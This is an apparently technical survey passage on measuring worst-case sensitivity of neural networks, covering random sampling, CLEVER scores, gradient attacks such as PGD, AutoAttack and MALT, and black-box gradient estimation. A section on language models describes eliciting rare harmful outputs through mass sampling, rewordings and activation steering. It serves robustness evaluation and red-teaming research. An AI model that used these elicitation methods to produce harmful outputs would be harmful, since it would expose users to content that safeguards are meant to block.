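For a linear function of d inputs with gradient g, random perturbations of length ε have a mean squared effect of ε²‖g‖²/d. Multiplying this by d and taking the square root gives the worst-case change, ε‖g‖. In the four-pixel example, where ‖g‖ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the mean squared effect is 0.0625. Multiplying by 4 gives 0.25, and the square root is 0.5, the worst-case change.

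This works surprisingly well in high dimensions. The component of a standard Gaussian vector along any fixed direction is standard normal for any d, a fact Rossolini also uses. The relative error of the estimated length is therefore about 1/√(2N) for N draws, or 2.2% for 1,000. But on the large image, the largest effect among the same 1,000 draws would be less than 1% of the worst case.

However, the corrected figure is an estimate, not a bound. Chance can push it above the true value, and the experimenter has not found a perturbation that produces the estimated effect. The estimate also depends on three conditions that often fail.

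The budget must be small enough for the function to be nearly linear. A random perturbation of length ε moves the input only about ε/√d along the gradient, so on the large image the experimenter measures the slope over 1/388 of the distance an attack would cover. The estimate is too high if the output levels off beyond that point and too low if it steepens. Curvature can also inflate the estimate. If the output rises by 0.001 whichever way the input moves, the correction turns that 0.001 into 0.39. The experimenter can cancel this error by measuring the output at x + δ and x − δ and taking half the difference.

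The measurements must also be very precise. Suppose each effect is the difference between two readings, each with independent noise of standard deviation s. The noise adds 2s² to the mean squared effect, and the correction multiplies that by d. On the large image, noise of 1% of the true sensitivity would make the estimate 5.6 times too high. The experimenter could subtract 2s² if they knew s exactly, but would still need about 190,000 draws to get the squared length to within 10%. Larger perturbations would produce effects that are easier to distinguish from the noise, but the function would be less linear over that larger range.

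Random sampling suits a single output and an ℓ2 budget. With several outputs, it recovers the sum of the squared singular values of the Jacobian instead of the largest square, so it overestimates the worst case by the square root of the stable rank, or a factor of about 3.2 for a stable rank of 10. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst case depends on the sum of the absolute derivatives, which can be anywhere from 1 to √d times the estimated gradient length.

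### Extrapolating to the maximum

Extreme value theory deals with the largest of many random draws. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, can have only three kinds of limiting distribution as the number of draws grows: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. An experimenter who knows that a quantity has a finite maximum can therefore fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest value from each of many batches and use its upper end as an estimate of the maximum.

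Fitting a reverse Weibull distribution directly to the effects of random perturbations would not work in high dimensions. For a linear function, the largest effect in a sample does follow a reverse Weibull in the limit, but the shape parameter is (d − 1)/2, or about 75,000 for the large image. With a shape parameter that large, the distribution is almost indistinguishable from a Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit. A million draws that reach only 1.3% of the maximum therefore could not be used to estimate it.

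The CLEVER score in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* avoids this problem by sampling gradient lengths instead of effects. The gradient at each sampled point already gives the steepest direction there, so the only unknown is how much its length varies from point to point. The calculation for one image and one wrong class goes as follows:

1. Take the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score.
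2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the gradient of the margin at each, and keep the largest length.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which makes 512,000 gradients in all.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 largest lengths, and use its upper end as the estimated local Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide the margin at the image by this constant, and cap the result at 5.

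If the constant were exact, the score would be a certificate, because no smaller perturbation could bring the margin to zero. Because the constant is estimated, the score is only an estimated lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The reverse Weibull distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly all images, but this shows only that it fits the sampled batch maxima, and the true maximum lies beyond them.

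The paper's results show that the score is not a true lower bound. For 25% of the images tested on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the score was larger than an adversarial perturbation that an attack had found. These attacks targeted the least likely class under the ℓ2 norm. The same happened for 4% of the images on two other networks. It did not happen under the ℓ∞ norm, but those scores may still be too large, since a stronger attack might have found smaller perturbations.

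Goodfellow's counterexample shows that the error can be much larger. Goodfellow takes a vulnerable network g and first passes its input through a staircase function,

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

which rounds each number up to one of c levels per unit. With c = 255, this merely reduces the input to 8-bit precision, so the network works as before and remains as easy to fool. But a staircase is flat almost everywhere. Every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER treats the network as a constant function that no perturbation can affect.

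CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase with sudden jumps is not one. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which make the function Lipschitz, and pointed out that the chance of sampling a ramp falls to zero as the ramps narrow. For an image of 150,528 numbers, the ramps would have to cover less than about one part in 10^11 of each number's range to keep 512,000 samples from hitting any of them. Ramps that narrow are still mathematically possible. Goodfellow also noted that rounding errors in a computer can cause similar failures by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when they do.

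Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know about any staircase and can work around it. Designers can apply the staircase when computing the network's input, but treat it as leaving the input unchanged when computing the gradient. The paper tested this method on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that block gradients, and neither made the network look more robust. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score fell from 0.356 for the plain network to 0.262 after cutting the colour depth to 3 bits, and to 0.278 after JPEG compression.

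This answers the staircase example, but only when the evaluator knows which layer is responsible and has a good substitute for it. It does not answer Goodfellow's more general objection. A network could have a small, steep region that no particular layer causes, and random points could miss it.

Weng and colleagues also introduced a version of the score for smooth networks. It uses the exact gradient at the image and samples the curvature around it, but it still relies on an extrapolated maximum. With the least likely class as the target, the two versions gave similar averages on one CIFAR-10 network, 0.057 for the original and 0.051 for the new one. Both were far below the 0.310 that an attack needed.

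For small networks, such estimates can be checked against an exact value. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) expresses the largest gradient norm as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then finds the exact maximum for the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. If stopped early, the solver still gives a valid upper bound. The running time can grow exponentially, so the method is unlikely to work on large image classifiers.

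### How much an attack reveals about random failure

Random draws provide little evidence about the worst case. Rossolini found that even a search with 700,000 draws per image fooled ResNet-50 on far fewer images than gradient attacks did, and the two methods became comparable only at large budgets. A successful attack may also provide little evidence about failure under random perturbations.

To examine the cases between random noise and an attack, he defined a directional perturbation risk, which is the probability that the network misclassifies an image after adding a random perturbation. The perturbation is a Gaussian vector with mean κv and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, rescaled to the same size as the attack's perturbation. Here v is the direction of the attack's perturbation, scaled to length 1. When κ is 0, the perturbation is ordinary random noise. As κ grows, the samples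 concentrate around v. Under the ℓ2 norm, their average cosine with v is about κ/√(d + κ²).

Rossolini used κ = d^(1/4), about 20 for ImageNet, as a reference point. The table gives his results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images. FGSM takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and MI-FGSM takes several steps with momentum. PGN adds noise and a penalty on curvature. Rossolini's own attack, DN, averages gradients over noisy versions of the current perturbation.

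| Attack | Fooled, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | Risk at κ ≈ 20 | κ needed for 25% risk | Fooled, ℓ2 budget 2.0 | Risk at κ ≈ 20 | κ needed for 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 | 97.3% | 26.6% | 19 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 | 88.3% | 20.0% | 25 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 7.9% | 54 | 99.7% | 19.7% | 24 |
| PGN | 100% | 6.1% | 67 | 99.9% | 16.5% | 27 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 | 97.0% | 5.4% | 75 |
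| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 | 100% | 6.9% | 56 |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, PGD with 20 steps fooled the network on every image, but only 1.5% of the noisy perturbations around its directions did so at the reference κ. FGSM fooled the network on fewer images, but noisy perturbations around its directions succeeded about six times as often. PGD perturbations often lie in narrow failure regions, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of noise of the same size. A plausible reason is that PGD keeps increasing the loss after crossing the decision boundary, and the direction of highest loss need not be the one in which the boundary is nearest.

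Even at the reference κ of 20, the noise is far from ordinary random noise. Its typical cosine with v is about 5%, while the best of a million random draws reaches about 1.3%, and the probability that a single draw reaches 5% is less than one in 10^80. Rossolini chose this κ because the shift is small compared with the total length of the noise, and he found that an image's risk at this κ was still fairly well correlated with its risk under pure noise. That correlation supports using the risk at κ = 20 to rank images, but the percentages in the table are not failure rates under random noise.

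### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers who test language models face a similar problem, because the output is partly random and a harmful response may be too rare to appear in testing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model's single most predictable response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

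Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. For each prompt, they measured p, the probability that a response shows the behaviour being tested, and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If the largest scores follow a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the highest p among many more prompts.

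The main experiment used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological tasks. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and they were within one power of ten 72% of the time. If the average error and the 72% figure describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

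The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt. They tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. More fundamentally, it forecasts the worst of n random prompts, not the worst possible prompt. The fitted line has no upper limit, so for a large enough n it predicts a probability near 1 for any model. Jones and colleagues discuss optimising prompts as an alternative, but note that it can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others.

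For most of these forecasts, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, since sampling many responses took a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues criticise this substitute and estimate the probability of any harmful response. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights and an automated judge that can make mistakes.

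A low probability of a harmful response to one prompt does not show that the probability is also low for similar prompts. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of responding harmfully was about one in 8 million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 28%.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare, severe results using only a model's responses. They start with 1,000 random prompts, keep the 10% with the most severe results, and generate variations that are at least as severe as the mildest of those. They repeat this until enough prompts cross a chosen threshold, then multiply the shares kept at each stage to get the probability of crossing it. Using 3,700 evaluations, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting,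 would produce at least 20,000 tokens (pieces of text) for about 1 in 3,000 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number of evaluations would have found about one such case. In four tests on other models, the average estimates fell within the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues did not validate the method for much rarer events.

These probabilities depend heavily on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues built 40-token prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model. Changing that second model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so they recommend using the estimates to compare models on the same prompts, not to predict how often users will see a failure.

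## Searching for the worst case with gradients

An experimenter who can compute a system's gradient can use it to find a damaging direction instead of relying on chance. For a linear function, one gradient gives the worst perturbation exactly. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so the experimenter has to recompute it as the search proceeds, and the search may end at a perturbation that is not the worst one.

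### One gradient solves the linear case

As described earlier, if f is linear with gradient g, the perturbation that raises the output most is δ = ε g/‖g‖ under an ℓ2 budget of ε and δ = ε sign(g) under an ℓ∞ budget of ε. Reversing either perturbation lowers the output by the same amount.

Computation is usually measured in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the output from the input. A backward pass computes all d derivatives of one output with respect to the input, and takes about as long as a forward pass. Two passes are therefore enough to solve the linear case, however many pixels the image has. A million random draws require a million forward passes and still greatly underestimate the worst case on a large image.

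The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the ℓ∞ formula to a neural network as if the network were linear. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, tested this approximation on two networks trained to resist attacks. As they moved from each image towards the edge of the budget, the gradient changed very little along random directions and noticeably more along the gradient's own direction. A gradient computed at the original image therefore becomes less accurate along the path an attack takes, which is why stronger attacks recompute it many times.

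### Several outputs and power iteration

A system with several outputs has a gradient for each of them, and the worst perturbation usually follows none of these exactly. For small ℓ2 perturbations, it lies along the input direction that the Jacobian J stretches most. Power iteration finds this direction as follows:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Jv, the rate at which the outputs change along v.
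3. Compute Jᵀu, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Repeat until the length of Jv stops growing.

Before the rescaling, each round multiplies v's component along the k-th singular direction by σ_k². The component with the largest singular value comes to dominate, and the second component shrinks relative to it by a factor of (σ₂/σ₁)² per round. If σ₁ and σ₂ are almost equal, convergence is slow, but this matters little because both directions are almost equally damaging.

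In the earlier four-pixel system with two outputs, Jv has a length of 2.24 at the starting vector v = (1, 0, 0, 0). The length rises to 4.90 after one round and 4.996 after two, compared with a maximum of 5.

The experimenter never needs to store J. A backward pass computes Jᵀu, and Jv is a directional derivative, which the experimenter can approximate by comparing the outputs at x and at a point slightly further along v. J can be enormous. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), which uses a version of power iteration that also handles other norms, reports that the Jacobian of an early layer in the image classifier VGG-19 would take up about 30 terabytes for a batch of 64 images.

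Power iteration determines v only up to its sign. Both signs have the same effect on a linear system, but they can differ on a network, so the experimenter should try both at the full budget. The better one can then be the starting point for a search that accounts for curvature. If the objective of that search is the squared length of the change in outputs, the search cannot start at zero, because the gradient is zero there.

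### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) treats the network as linear only for one step at a time. Despite its name, it climbs the objective instead of descending. A typical run has the following steps:

1. Choose an objective to maximise, such as the output itself.
2. Start at δ = 0 or at a random perturbation within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective at x + δ.
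4. Move δ by a step of size η, along the gradient for an ℓ2 budget or along its signs for an ℓ∞ budget.
5. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed perturbation.
6. Measure the objective, and keep the best perturbation found so far.
7. Return to step 3 until a stopping rule applies, reducing η along the way.

Chan (2020) derives the ℓ∞ version by maximising, at each step, a linear approximation of the objective around the current point. Textbook gradient ascent instead adds η times the raw gradient. Cevher (2024) notes in lecture slides that practitioners prefer sign steps. One advantage of sign steps and other normalised steps is that their size does not depend on the gradient's length, which can vary greatly across a network's input space.

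Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo show that projection takes little computation for both norms. For the ℓ2 norm, the experimenter multiplies an oversized δ by ε/‖δ‖. For the ℓ∞ norm, the experimenter sets any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. Images also have a limited brightness range, so the experimenter clips x + δ to between 0 and 1. Clipping can only shrink each pixel's change, so the perturbation stays within the budget.

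The step size is harder to choose. Large steps explore the allowed set but keep overshooting the maximum, while small steps reliably increase the objective but may never leave the starting region. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few iterations, so an attack that ran for 1,000 iterations was not necessarily strong.

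Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the allowed set, and may halve it at fixed checkpoints. In a 100-iteration run, these are iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the objective. It also halves the step if the best value has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. APGD also adds momentum, so each move keeps part of the previous one.

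Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy as the objective, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The gains were modest on average, with APGD leaving a robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version that most often did best.

An experimenter measuring robust accuracy can stop the attack as soon as the predicted label is wrong. To estimate sensitivity, the experimenter should continue until the passes run out or the objective stops improving, and then report the highest value from the whole run, since the last value may be lower. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found in *AttackBench* that many attack implementations return only the last perturbation.

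### What random starts add

A small example shows how PGD can stop in the wrong place. Let the input be two-dimensional, the ℓ2 budget 1 and the change in output

f(δ) = δ₁ + 2δ₂².

The allowed perturbations form the unit disk, and the gradient is (1, 4δ₂). At δ = 0 the gradient is (1, 0), so the first step goes to the right. The second coordinate stays at zero, so the gradient remains (1, 0) and the search reaches the edge of the disk at (1, 0), where f is 1. Any further step leaves the disk, and projection returns the search to the same point.

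If the search now starts at (0, 0.1) with normalised steps of size 0.5, its path bends upwards, because the gradient's second component is positive and grows with δ₂. The value of f is 0.63, 1.59 and 1.80 after the first three steps and 2.11 after the eighth. On the edge of the disk δ₂² = 1 − δ₁², so f equals 2 + δ₁ − 2δ₁². Its maximum there is 2.125, at the two points where δ₁ = 1/4 and δ₂ is about ±0.97.

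The run from zero therefore has a tightness ratio of 1/2.125, or 47%. More iterations or smaller steps would not improve it, but almost any random start would, because only starts with δ₂ exactly zero end at (1, 0).

Functions with several separate maxima require more than one random start. Adding 0.2δ₂ to f raises the upper maximum to 2.32 and lowers the other to 1.93. Slightly under half of random starts now lead to the lower one. An experimenter who ran PGD once could therefore report 1.93, but the chance that ten independent starts would all end there is less than one in a thousand. In general, if a single run reaches the best maximum with probability q, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 10%, a 95% chance of finding it takes 29 runs. The experimenter does not know q, so even a large number of restarts gives no guarantee.

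Restarts also use passes that could have gone into a longer run. Cinà and colleagues allowed every attack 2,000 passes per image and scored it by how close it came to the best result from any attack they tested. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, APGD scored about 91% with one start per run. A software library's implementation, which used five starts by default, scored about 26% because it ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets.

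Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, divided passes among several attacks, random restarts and target classes with a greedy algorithm that repeatedly gave more passes to whichever run was expected to improve most per pass. For ℓ∞ budgets, restarts received 45% of the first 4,000 passes and 73% of a total of 12,000. The algorithm first ran several attacks once each, then used most of the remaining passes to restart them.

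### Choosing the objective

A classifier's label is a poor objective for a gradient attack because it is constant almost everywhere and changes only in jumps. The attacker needs a smooth quantity that rises as the label comes closer to changing. The usual choices are functions of the logits, the classifier's raw scores for the classes before it converts them into probabilities.

The traditional objective is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Its gradient can become tiny when the classifier is confident and correct. With two classes, the gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of the wrong logit minus the correct logit, and if the correct logit is 20 higher, 1 − p is about two billionths. Normalised steps can compensate for a short gradient but not for rounding errors in such small numbers, and when the difference is larger, many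 derivatives round to exactly zero. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 79.67% using APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a different objective.

The logit margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, avoids the factor of 1 − p. It is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides this margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the margin is −2 and the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the margin to −20 but leaves the label and the DLR unchanged. Across the 43 networks, switching APGD from cross-entropy to the DLR lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%, a much larger drop than APGD's step-size rule had produced.

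*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the probability margin, which is the probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the correct class. The margin's gradient is a weighted sum of two other gradients, one that lowers the probability of the correct class and one that raises the probability of the most probable wrong class. On 11 ImageNet networks, attacks using this margin reduced robust accuracy to an average of 1.22 percentage points below that reached with the best of three older objectives in the same number of steps.

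An experimenter estimating the sensitivity of a single unit or neuron model can maximise the raw activation f(x + δ) directly, without any of these substitutes, because the output is already a number. Maximising something else, such as the classifier's cross-entropy, and then measuring the unit's activation would still give a valid lower bound, but probably a loose one.

Sensitivity is the largest change in either direction, so the experimenter should run two searches, one that raises f and one that lowers it, each with its own restarts, and keep the larger change. The two changes are equal in size for a linear function but can be very different for a nonlinear one. In the original disk example, f is zero at the centre, can rise by 2.125 and can fall by only 1, at (−1, 0). A single search that maximised the absolute change could miss the larger change. Starting from (−0.3, 0.1), where f is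 −0.28, it would lower f further and stop at an absolute change of 1. Similarly, a ReLU unit with an activation of 2 can fall by at most 2 but may be able to rise much further.

### Fixed budgets and smallest fooling perturbations

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which searches for the perturbation of size at most ε that has the largest effect and has to be rerun for each new value of ε. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This produces a distance for each image, and the experimenter can use these distances to estimate robust accuracy at every budget.

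Scionis and colleagues converted APGD into a minimum-norm attack by letting the budget vary during the run. The first budget is the linear approximation's estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, which is the margin divided by the gradient's length. (For an ℓ∞ distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute derivatives.) For the linear four-pixel classifier, this estimate is 0.3/5 = 0.06, which is the exact distance. For a network, the attack shrinks the budget whenever the current perturbation causes a misclassification and enlarges it otherwise, with smaller and smaller adjustments.

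Fixed-budget attacks can also be converted into minimum-perturbation attacks without changing the attacks themselves, by running them repeatedly to search for the smallest ε at which they succeed. When Cinà and colleagues did this, APGD was among the best attacks they tested, even compared with methods designed to minimise the perturbation.

For a numerical output, the two kinds of search are closely related, because if a minimum-norm attack finds a perturbation of size r that changes the output by t, then S(x, r) is at least t. Fixed-budget attacks suit comparisons of sensitivity at an agreed ε, but minimum-norm attacks are more useful when the choice of ε is arbitrary and might change which of two systems ranks higher.

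### AutoAttack

In 2020 it was hard to compare published defences, because their designers chose the attacks and settings themselves. Croce and Hein proposed a standard test, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 iterations.
- APGD with a targeted version of the DLR, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. It runs for 100 iterations on each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
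- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses linear approximations of the decision boundary, again with nine target classes and 100 iterations each.
- Square Attack, the random search that uses only the classifier's scores, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table gives results for five of the 49 networks in Croce and Hein's main test, all under ℓ∞ budgets. Each figure is the percentage of images that the network still classified correctly.

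| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network A | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| CIFAR-10, network B | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, network C | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
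| ImageNet | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 33.38 |

Network A is typical of the CIFAR-10 results: the three gradient attacks performed similarly, and Square did worse. Networks B and C show why AutoAttack needs several different attacks. APGD with cross-entropy almost completely failed on network B, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss fooled it on every image. FAB did not fool network C on any image, and Square did better there than any of the gradient attacks.

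AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

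Six years later, it remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Some researchers shorten it to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omitted FAB, cut the gradient attacks to 40 iterations and used only a quarter of the test images. It reported accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench.

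### Which class to aim for

Targeted attacks are often much stronger than untargeted ones. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted DLR beat the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons, once by more than 12 percentage points. But each ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes, and targeting all of them would take far too long. AutoAttack targets only the nine with the highest logits, on the assumption that these are the easiest to reach.

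Melamed and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail even for a linear classifier. The logit gap between the current class and class j has to close before the label can change to j. The rate at which it can close, per unit of ℓ2 distance, is the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients. The boundary with class j is therefore at distance

(z_c − z_j) / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_j‖,

where z_c is the current class's logit and z_j is that of class j. If one class trails by 1 and the gradient difference has length 2, its boundary is 0.5 away. Another class might trail by 3, but if its gradient difference has length 10, its boundary is only 0.3 away and it is the better target.

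The MALT attack computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and runs targeted APGD on the nine with the smallest ratios. On one ImageNet photograph, it succeeded with the class that had the 52nd-highest logit, a class that AutoAttack would not have targeted. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 did not change the robust accuracy of the network tested.

MALT needs at most 1,900 passes per image. It uses 100 backward passes to rank the classes, and 900 forward and 900 backward passes to attack them. AutoAttack needs up to 9,727, more than half of them for Square. In timed runs, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. On the nine networks tested, it also succeeded on every image where AutoAttack had succeeded, and its few additional successes lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points. MALT's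 main benefit is therefore speed, at least on these networks, which were trained to resist attacks. It may be less reliable on networks like C, where Square was the strongest attack, because it has no equivalent of Square.

### Other attacks since 2024

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA), by Xie and colleagues, takes 100 steps. The first 25 use only one term of the probability margin, either raising the rival class's probability or lowering the correct class's, and the rest use the full margin. Within each stage, the step size falls from 2ε towards zero along a cosine curve. On 29 networks from the RobustBench rankings, PMA came within 0.4 percentage points of AutoAttack in 3% of the running time. PMA+, which adds targeted APGD, was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 networks and took a quarter of the time.

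In *MOS-Attack*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) optimised up to eight objectives together. Their attack maintains a small set of perturbations and scores each objective by the best value that any perturbation in the set achieves. It then tries to raise the lowest of these scores, using smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum so that gradients exist. Different perturbations can therefore cover different objectives. They reported better results than from running eight separate attacks, one for each objective.

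Scionis and colleagues offer sets of minimum-norm attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes, so users can choose how much computation to run instead of having a single fixed test. They chose the sets using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. On a score that covers all perturbation budgets, the 4,000-pass set matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks under the ℓ2 norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the 12,000-pass set did so on 10 of the 13.

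### What extra passes gain

Counting iterations can be misleading, because an iteration of one attack may take more computation than an iteration of another. Cinà and colleagues found implementations that computed the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one, so they counted every forward and backward pass. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets, FGSM scored 63% of the best known result with 60 passes, including the search for the smallest budget. APGD scored 97.5% with 1,530 passes, but one older attack used 1,961 and scored about the same as FGSM.

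Results from Xie and colleagues for one ImageNet network, Swin-L, show how quickly the gains diminish. The network was trained on adversarial examples and classified 78.18% of the unaltered images correctly. The pass counts below are upper limits calculated from each attack's settings.

| Attack (ℓ∞ budget of 4/255) | Passes per image, at most | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | about 200 | 59.47% |
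| PGD, probability margin | about 200 | 57.97% |
| PMA | about 200 | 57.35% |
| PMA+ | about 2,000 | 57.20% |
| AutoAttack | about 9,700 | 57.26% |

The first 200 passes lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points. Using the same number of passes more effectively lowered it by another 2.1 points, and the 1,800 extra passes in PMA+ lowered it by only 0.15 more. An experimenter with limited computing time should therefore improve the objective and step sizes before adding iterations.

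Ordinarily trained networks need even fewer passes. In Rossolini's tests, a single gradient step was enough to fool ResNet-50 on most images.

A search may fall short of the true maximum even when extra passes gain little. When Xie and colleagues combined PMA with 16 other attacks, the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell to 67.07%, almost one percentage point below AutoAttack's figure. A stronger attack might lower it further. Likewise, the largest change a gradient attack finds is only a lower bound on worst-case sensitivity. In high dimensions this bound is usually much tighter than one from random sampling, but it can be looser if the gradients give no useful direction, as with Goodfellow's staircase.

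## Searching without access to gradients

An experimenter who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot compute a gradient directly, but has alternatives to random sampling. The experimenter can estimate the gradient from enough well-chosen queries, or use a cruder search that finds damaging perturbations with far fewer queries. Another option is to compute a perturbation on a different model and measure its effect on the system being tested.

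### Finite differences

To estimate the derivative with respect to one input number, the experimenter adds a small amount h to that number and divides the change in output by h. Doing this for all d input numbers takes d + 1 queries, including one for the unchanged input. On the four-pixel system, five queries recover the gradient (2, −1, 2, 4) exactly. For a smooth nonlinear function whose outputs have no noise, the experimenter can make the error as small as they like by shrinking h.

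Estimating the gradient by finite differences takes d + 1 queries for an input with d dimensions, or 150,529 for a 224 by 224 colour image. For a linear function under an ℓ2 budget, this gradient gives the exact worst case, while the best of the same number of random draws would reach about 1.2% of it. The number of random draws needed to reach any fixed fraction of the worst case grows exponentially with d, while the number of finite-difference queries grows only in proportion to d.

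This is still a lot of queries for one gradient. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) puts the number at 268,204 for Inception-v3, which takes slightly larger images. A 100-step PGD run that estimated every gradient this way would take about 27 million queries.

### Combining random probes

A random perturbation rarely does much damage, but its effect gives some information about the gradient. A small perturbation u changes the output by about g·u, which measures how much of the gradient g lies along u. Adding up many random perturbations, each multiplied by the change it caused, gives an estimate of the gradient. Natural evolution strategies (NES), a common method in black-box attacks, works this way.

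With k random probes and k much smaller than d, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(k/d), which is also the fraction of the worst case that a full search of a random k-dimensional subspace achieves. On the large image, 1,000 probes therefore give a direction that achieves about 8% of the worst case. Random sampling achieves less than 1% with the same probes because it keeps only the most damaging one, whereas the estimate combines the measurements from all of them.

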